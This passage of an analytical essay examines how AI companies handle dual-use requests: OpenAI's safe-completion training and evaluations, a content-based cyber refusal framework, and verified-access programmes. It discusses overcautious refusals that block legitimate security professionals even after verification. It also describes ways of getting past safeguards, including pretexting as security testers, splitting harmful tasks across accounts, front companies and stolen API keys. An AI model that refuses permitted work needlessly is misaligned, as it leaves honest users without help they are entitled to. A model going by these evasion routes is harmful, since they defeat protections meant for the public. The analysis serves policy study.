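The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns from examples of good replies. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written policy. OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt together with the policy and records its reasoning and answer. A second model throws out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, but removes the policy from the prompt so the model has to learn the rules instead of reading them each time.

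The model learns three kinds of reply from the examples. It answers harmless requests directly. If a policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives guidance too general to follow as instructions. If it can't safely meet even part of a request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing. The old policy required models to refuse anything that closely resembled advice for breaking the law. The new one bases the decision on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to doing harm, so a model may now describe car thieves' methods in broad terms. A model should still refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask a general question that the policy otherwise allows, but a wrongdoer who doesn't reveal their plan can get a general answer.

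In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out replies and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Two other models score each reply from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a severe breach and somewhere in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's underlying goals in another way, for example with a clear refusal and useful alternatives. The reward for reply *i* is

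r*ᵢ* = h*ᵢ* × s*ᵢ*

Here are three possible replies to a dual-use question, with invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a dangerous answer or a useless one gets a low overall score. But an answer that breaches the policy can still score higher than one that follows it. If the full instructions were only a minor breach and scored 0.7 for safety, their overall score would be 0.70, higher than the careful reply's. The outcome therefore depends largely on how steeply the safety score falls as the details get more dangerous.

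The formula doesn't account for who is asking. A convincing cover story still takes little effort under this system, but it should gain the user less, because the reply omits the details with or without one.

### What OpenAI measured

In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so part of any improvement may come from GPT-5 being a better model.

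The test used about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT users on safety-related subjects. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader marked each reply safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer. Another grader rated how harmful the unsafe replies were. The table shows how safe completions, or GPT-5, compared with the older approach:

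| Prompts | Safety, controlled | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, controlled | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 | Unsafe replies, both comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher | Higher | Fewer of moderate severity |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 points higher | Slightly higher | Higher | Fewer of moderate severity |
| Malicious | Similar | 10 points higher | Over 1 point higher | Much higher | Fewer of high severity |

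The safety figures are in percentage points, and the helpfulness figure is on the four-point scale. In the controlled experiment, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably mild.

OpenAI ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk. The controlled models were equally safe, and the one with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 scored better than o3 on both measures. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A wrongdoer who got an unsafe reply would therefore usually have gained less from GPT-5 than from o3.

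Human reviewers also compared GPT-5's and o3's replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. In the controlled experiment, the safety gap was smaller (90% against 87%) and the helpfulness gap about the same (53% against 30%). OpenAI chose reviewers with a good record in office-type work, who may not have known which technical details, such as those of a chemical process, matter to an attacker.

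### Honest users who get less

The helpfulness scores leave out some of the people who lose, because the grader scored only safe replies. When o3 gave a full answer that broke the policy, the average did not include it.

Suppose ten honest people ask dual-use questions. The old model answers five in full, each answer worth 4, and refuses the other five, each refusal worth 1. The full answers count as unsafe and are left out of the helpfulness average, so the old model scores 1. The new model gives all ten a partial answer worth 3, so measured helpfulness rises by two points. Averaged over all ten people, it rises only from 2.5 to 3, and the five who used to get full answers are worse off. The human reviewers compared all the replies, including unsafe ones, and still preferred GPT-5, so leaving out unsafe replies can't explain the whole improvement. But they were judging answers to other people's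 questions, and a technician who needed the figures might have disagreed.

The three labels are also a poor guide to who gained, because OpenAI assigned them from the prompts alone, without information about who wrote them. Benign prompts probably come mostly from ordinary users. Dual-use prompts come from professionals and students, but also from adversaries careful enough to hide their purpose. Malicious prompts probably come from careless, low-skill adversaries, but also from novelists, jokers, people testing the limits and some professionals. OpenAI says its labelling leans towards calling dual-use prompts malicious, and its example of a hard case is "exploit this buffer overflow", which is ordinary work for a security tester. The nine-point safety gain on dual-use prompts therefore includes details withheld both from attackers and from people who needed them.

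The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, but wrongdoers probably didn't benefit most. A reply scores 2 if it gives no help with the task but offers safety education or advice on the user's wellbeing, so replacing a bare refusal with a warning is enough to gain a point. OpenAI breaks its results down into illicit activity, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm, so we can infer little from them about what happens to people at risk.

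### Later models

OpenAI has kept the method. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still has a section on safe completions. OpenAI has renamed its main safety measure, which was "not_unsafe" for GPT-5.2 and is "safe completion rate" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The old measure checked that the model produced nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, and the new definition is nearly the same but also covers the model's actions. A curt refusal should pass this test, so a high rate doesn't show that users are getting useful partial answers.

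OpenAI measures needless refusals separately. It reports that, overall, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful with legitimate ones, but the biology results look more like a trade-off. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.989 for not refusing benign prompts, up from 0.917 for GPT-5.5, while its safety scores on severe and dual-use prompts each fell by 0.015. Compared with Sol, Astra's safety score rose from 0.943 to 0.998 on severe prompts and from 0.911 to 0.970 on dual-use ones, while its score on benign prompts fell to 0.978.

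A SecureBio test that OpenAI includes in the same document suggests the same thing. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Both biologists with harmless questions and people with harmful ones were probably a little better off with Sol.

In cybersecurity, Astra is more cautious with higher-risk accounts, which can't get most of the dual-use help available to other users. OpenAI is in effect judging the user again, but it can now consider the account's record as well as how one request sounds.

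The method looks weaker in outside tests. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, but that rate averaged only 7.9%. Larger models still mostly either complied or refused. The benchmark's standard may differ from OpenAI's, and the models are now more than a year old.

The trained behaviour can disappear between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in one biology test after OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full set of safeguards had always refused these requests, so ordinary users would not have noticed the lapse.

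### Judging the content of a request

Safe completions deal with how much to say, but a company still has to decide which requests deserve a full answer. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do that without guessing at motives. Most of them work at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. They found that three leading models refused a request but complied when only its introduction changed. Their framework ignores any stated purpose and rates the request's technical substance on five dimensions.

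One of their examples is a harmless defensive request. The user asks the model to review the settings for an organisation's internet domain and suggest changes that would make its web addresses and emails harder to forge. Linder and colleagues rate it as follows:

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
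| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer takes | Practitioner, with about 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Quite uncommon |

The ratings alone don't determine whether a company allows the request, because each company has to choose a policy. Linder and colleagues sketch three. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses this one. The risk is presumably medium because bad changes to the same settings could cut off an organisation's website or email. The other two use all five dimensions and allow the request.

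These dimensions overlap with the terms in the formula for new answers. Offensive risk resembles the harm per answer. Technical complexity is a rough guide to *a*, since a simple answer is often available from a search engine. Expected frequency indicates how many honest users a refusal would hurt. For example, people often want a program to start automatically on a Windows computer, but seldom on a particular kind of network device. Both requests fall in the same class in a catalogue of attack techniques, but under the framework the network device request counts as rarer and riskier.

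A rule that favours common requests suits most defenders but disadvantages specialists with unusual jobs. Linder and colleagues accept that many rare requests are legitimate, and they think the frequencies should come from real data instead of experts' impressions. The measure also leaves out how often attackers make the same request. Because a request could be common among both groups, Linder and colleagues suggest that the ratio of defenders' to attackers' frequencies may matter more.

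Ignoring stated purposes takes away the advantage that GTG-1002, the Chinese state group, got from posing as security testers. But honest professionals also can't improve their chances of getting help by explaining why they are asking. It is hard to know whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, because the framework is based on experts' judgement and no company has published results from using it.

### Putting the pieces together

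Both approaches assess what a single reply would add, but a harmful project may consist of parts that look harmless on their own. Someone who knows which parts they need can ask for them separately and combine the answers. Doing this takes patience and enough expertise to fill the gaps, so it should favour sophisticated adversaries over novices. GTG-1002 split its attacks into routine-looking tasks, and Linder and colleagues concede that their framework could miss such a case.

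Monitoring whole accounts can help. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that a company can stop this kind of misuse if it can tell which requests belong together. The paper also concludes that if the company can't tell the attacker's accounts from those of honest newcomers, stronger protection necessarily blocks more honest people.

This is a serious weakness, but safe completions didn't create it. If each part looks harmless, a model with the older training would answer it too. The newer method adds a general overview where the older one refused, and an expert has little use for that. Suppose a project takes ten pieces of knowledge, and the model explains six general ones but withholds four specific ones. A novice goes from none to six and can't finish, though the overview may tell them what to look for next. An expert who already has the four specific pieces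 very likely has the six general ones too. The overview is most useful to a skilled person working outside their own field, who may have the hardest pieces but lack some of the basic ones.

OpenAI acknowledges that users can combine permitted steps across sessions and accounts. For biology, it argues that one answer slipping through matters less than it might seem, because an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their own problems. Refusals, blocks and account bans make that help harder to get. The laboratory trial with novices supports this argument, since most of them failed at the practical work even with a model to consult. The argument is weaker for experienced biologists, the group the objection is about, because they would need less troubleshooting.

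Partial answers are an even weaker safeguard against hacking, where an AI agent can do the work and fix its own mistakes. For hacking, OpenAI relies more on watching what accounts do over time. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 this way, but only after several break-ins. A group that spreads its work over enough unconnected accounts may not leave a detectable pattern. The company must then either refuse more honest users or find out who is behind the accounts.

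## Does limiting the latitude to verified users keep it from attackers?

OpenAI and Anthropic already run verified access programmes, mostly in cybersecurity, that check customers' identities and loosen safeguards only for those approved.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme in February. By April, users who passed the strictest checks could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI has since released newer cyber models and renamed the programme Daybreak.

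Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. A separate programme loosened the safeguards on its weaker Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the current version of that programme, which has had three tiers since October. All three include Mythos models.

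| Level | Who may apply | Main checks | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults on a paid plan, organisations | Identity check and hardware security key for individuals, business check for organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Separate approval and stronger verification | Penetration testing, exploit development |
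| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals on a paid plan, organisations | Photo ID, business details for organisations, description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of security work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Penetration testing, exploit development |
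| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. On its programme pages, neither company states how many applicants it has accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how selective the checks are.

Anthropic started cautiously but now gives individuals more latitude than OpenAI does. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use a Mythos model with somewhat looser safeguards. OpenAI gives individuals with Blue access fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps the standard safeguards on Astra.

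Some work is off limits at every level of access. Anthropic's list includes extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI's approved customers may not attack systems without permission, and they can't pass their access on to their own customers.

Customers also accept closer monitoring. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, although organisations already exempt from this for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval even within Red, and by default OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from IP addresses the customer has registered, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

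### One known flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much the levels can differ. Its example is CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. A defender who has installed the patch may want to attack a vulnerable copy of the software, then repeat the attack on a patched copy to confirm that it fails.

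OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit and instructions for using it. With standard safeguards, the system either blocked the request or had the model offer safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. A scanner is enough for a defender who only needs to know what to update, but it can't show that a patch stops the attack.

At the middle level, GPT-5.5 wrote a vulnerable test server, an exploit and the instructions. It also offered to add a patched version for comparison, which would complete the defender's test. But when OpenAI asked it to try the exploit on a live website, it declined and suggested ways to check for the flaw without attacking anything.

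GPT-5.5-Cyber, at the top level, also complied with the second request. It wrote a program to attack the live site and tried it on the local test server, where it took control and read details of the system.

The second request included a web address but nothing about who owned the site. The address was a placeholder, so nobody was at risk, but a real customer could enter a competitor's address just as easily. OpenAI verifies who the customer is, but it still depends on the customer's word and on monitoring to know whether the customer has permission to attack a particular target.

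OpenAI has since redefined the levels. Its current overview lists validating patches under Blue and developing proof-of-concept exploits under Red, though this test needs both. The onboarding guide suggests the same request to check that a customer's access works. In its example of a successful response, the patched copy rejects the attack, but the guide also includes an example of a refusal and warns that a refusal doesn't prove the customer lacks access. A Blue customer therefore can't count on getting the exploit.

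For more advanced work, Blue makes very little difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests such as getting past a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

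Nearly all the new latitude for this kind of work goes to Red customers. The test doesn't cover everyday defensive work, where Blue may help much more.

The answers available through Red could do serious harm if attackers got them. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber complies with a request to write a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. A tester could use the tool to show a client what a break-in would expose, but it could also let a thief take over someone's accounts.

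### Why an identity is harder to fake than a purpose

Typing a false purpose into a chat takes almost no effort, but verification, like the audits discussed earlier, makes lying riskier. A company that checks a passport or a business register is more likely to catch a lie, and someone it bans needs a new identity to return, not just a new email address.

GTG-1002, the Chinese state group, only had to claim to work for security firms. To get Red Team Access, it would have to present a firm with a registered address and evidence of its work.

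Verification could also help honest testers like the student cyber-defenders, whose claims of authorisation seemed to count against them. A verified customer's account already shows their status, so they don't have to argue for it in the prompt.

Some of the checks depend on what applicants say about themselves. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they run background checks and control their outgoing network traffic. Lying in an attestation is riskier for the applicant than lying in a chat because the organisation has signed up under its own name, but that risk matters less to people who set up the organisation to deceive.

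### Who could still get in

An attacker could steal access from a customer who has it. Criminals already steal customers' API keys, and one used a victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires customers with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting keys from them on December 15. A seven-day limit would have cut that criminal off sooner, unless they could steal the replacement too.

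OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key and turns off password and text-message logins for their accounts. This makes it much harder to trick someone into giving away their login. But an intruder who controls the defender's computer may still be able to use the account while its owner is logged in. There seems to be no public case of an attacker using a stolen account to get looser safeguards, so the danger to verified customers is inferred from other thefts.

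OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that it corrected "a technical issue in our verification process", removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited those users to apply again. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected, whether any belonged to attackers or what the users did with the access. The error may have let in only honest people who hadn't completed a step. If an attacker did get in, the completion rates suggest that Blue gave them little help with advanced attacks, though it may have helped more with simpler ones.

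A dishonest employee of an approved firm, or someone who took a job there to get access, wouldn't have to fool the AI company. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users at the higher tiers reduce the number of people who could do this. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to everyone in the organisation. This risk is also conjecture, since the companies' programme documents don't describe a case of it.

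Front companies are a more plausible route to verified access for a state. The Russian propagandists behind the fake research centre in Latin America weren't seeking that access, but a state could use the same method to set up a small security firm to apply for it.

To be verified by Anthropic, a small testing firm with no accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and recent evidence of work for a client. An intelligence agency could meet these requirements or buy a firm that already does, but few low-skill criminals could.

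Another accepted form of evidence is a recent credit in the firm's own name in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. A credit is good evidence of skill but not of good intentions. For instance, the group with the two Chinese undergraduates might have earned a credit by reporting one of the possible flaws it found. Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer might still notice something wrong.

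A government might not need a front company if it can order a genuine one to cooperate. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, says the company considers the risk that someone could compel access or divert it to another use, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules address a danger that a passport check could not detect, but they also count against honest firms.

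### When the applicant really is a scientist

The problem is harder in biology because the person asking may be who they say they are, like the scientists in Anthropic's September misuse report. Checking their degrees and employers would have confirmed their stories.

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. In early September, researchers could join only by invitation, according to IntuitionLabs. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen those safeguards, so an attacker who obtained it would still need separate approval for biology.

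OpenAI also has a biology programme, which covers only research that an institution has authorised. The institution may know more about the project than an AI company could learn from a chat. But the requirement gives little protection if the institution itself is running a weapons programme, and it excludes biologists who work on their own.

### Which honest users stay outside

Independent security researchers can get the lower levels of access but usually not the higher ones. OpenAI doesn't take individual applications for Red, although it has made some exceptions, and Anthropic reserves Red Team Access for organisations. Someone who works alone testing websites may do the same work and have the same certificates as a large firm's staff, yet still be limited to defensive help.

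New and small firms can apply, but qualifying is harder for them. Well-known testing firms can point to an accreditation. A firm in its first year can't meet the registration requirement, however good its testers are, and the controls on devices and networks cost money. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says demand is slowing reviews.

Even Defense Access's two-day target for approval could be too long for an organisation under attack. Hugging Face reconstructed its break-in within hours once it had a model that would help. A hospital that applies only after finding an intruder may be approved after the urgent work is over, so the programme mostly helps defenders who enrolled beforehand.

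Both companies offer some help to organisations that lack their own security staff. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to use its models on a customer's behalf, as long as the firm's staff review the results and the customer never prompts the model. A hospital that can afford to hire such a firm could benefit without applying to Anthropic itself.

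Location can exclude even well-qualified people. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates. The US government also takes part in the review for Specialized Access, which may put off some foreign organisations that would otherwise qualify.

Some applicants fail for reasons they can't discover. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi describes about ten failed attempts with an identity card and passport, although Saudi Arabia is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. The cause may have been technical, since another user in the discussion had trouble on Windows and Android but succeeded on an Apple device. An August version of OpenAI's troubleshooting guide said that failed applicants couldn't retry or appeal. OpenAI now allows another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still can't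 overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

Other people could pass the checks but don't want to hand over what the companies ask for. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside identity-checking company, holds applicants' documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. This means fewer copies, but applicants still have to trust both companies. The data-retention rule is a separate obstacle for firms that have promised clients that their code will stay confidential.

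### Refusals after approval

Security professionals also complain that verification doesn't reliably stop the refusals. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes verified users who get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal to the same request on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says this matters because a suspected flaw may turn out to be unreachable or to depend on a rare configuration, and testers can hardly confirm that it is dangerous without trying to exploit it.

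Some approved testers may still get refusals because nobody turned on the looser safeguards for them. At OpenAI, an administrator has to enable them, and a user may also have to turn on a setting for each request. Anthropic's larger customers have to assign access to particular teams. But missed steps can't explain all the complaints, because by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.5-Cyber completes only 57.3% of advanced requests with Red access.

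OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber addresses the complaints about that model. The jump to 95.0% supports this for Red customers, at least on OpenAI's own test. Blue customers still get almost none of those answers. Anthropic warns that approved users may have some permitted work refused or blocked while it refines its safeguards.

Several practitioners have turned to open-weight models instead. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA's source that the restrictions push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese models such as the GLM family, which need no approval. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said his colleagues look for flaws and develop exploits using local systems so that the material stays in-house. Looser safeguards alone would probably not win back a firm like Crowdfense, because it would still have to send its most valuable secrets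 to another company.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes why a software engineer decided not to apply for verified access. Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting for approval, handing over a passport and losing any exemption from data retention. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, running on servers in the EU, to confirm the flaw and help fix it.

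The retention rule is less strict than the complaint suggests, since some existing exemptions carry over. But Anthropic says everyday secure development doesn't require verification, and a one-line fix to one's own product sounds like everyday development. The engineer's experience suggests that the ordinary safeguards were too broad, and a better application process wouldn't correct that.

People who switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, have less to gain if restrictions on closed models are loosened later. But if the strongest closed models can find flaws that GLM can't, those people miss the flaws, and an attacker who gets through verification may find them.

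### How verification divides the gain

To see how verification changes who gets the new answers, suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company blocks a million requests, 990,000 of them honest, and that its old safeguards worked well against skilled attackers. Staff at established organisations send 90,000 of the honest requests, independent researchers and small firms send 100,000, and everyone else sends 800,000.

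The rates in this example are all invented. Suppose the stated-purpose rule lets through 20% of each honest group's requests. Verified access lets through 80% of requests from established organisations, 20% from independents and small firms, and 1% from other honest users. It also lets through 1% from low-skill adversaries and 10% from sophisticated ones, perhaps because one sophisticated group in ten sets up a convincing front company.

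| New answers | Stated purpose | Verified access |
|---|---|---|
| Established organisations | 16,200 | 64,800 |
| Independents and small firms | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Other honest users | 144,000 | 7,200 |
| Low-skill adversaries | 630 | 63 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 760 | 80 |

With the same estimates of harm as before, verified access causes about 89% less added harm than the stated-purpose rule. Honest users as a whole get about half as many new answers as under that rule, but established organisations get four times as many. Other honest users get 95% fewer, mostly because they never apply for verification.

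The reduction in harm depends on keeping skilled attackers out. If half of their requests got through instead of a tenth, they would gain 400 answers. Each new answer to an honest user would then come with slightly more harm than under the stated-purpose rule, even though the company had checked everyone's documents. A few front companies could account for that half, since each can send many requests once verified. Low-skill attackers hardly affect the result.

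People who never apply for verified access can still benefit from what verified users do. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome, and Google fixed it for everyone who uses the browser. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its announcement, but faster work at a firm like this could protect all of its clients.

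Those benefits reach people mainly through widely used software and paid security services. They do less for someone who maintains obscure software that no approved firm has reason to examine. That person could apply for access, but may well have a request refused before learning that the access programme exists, and until then gets only what the company allows everyone.
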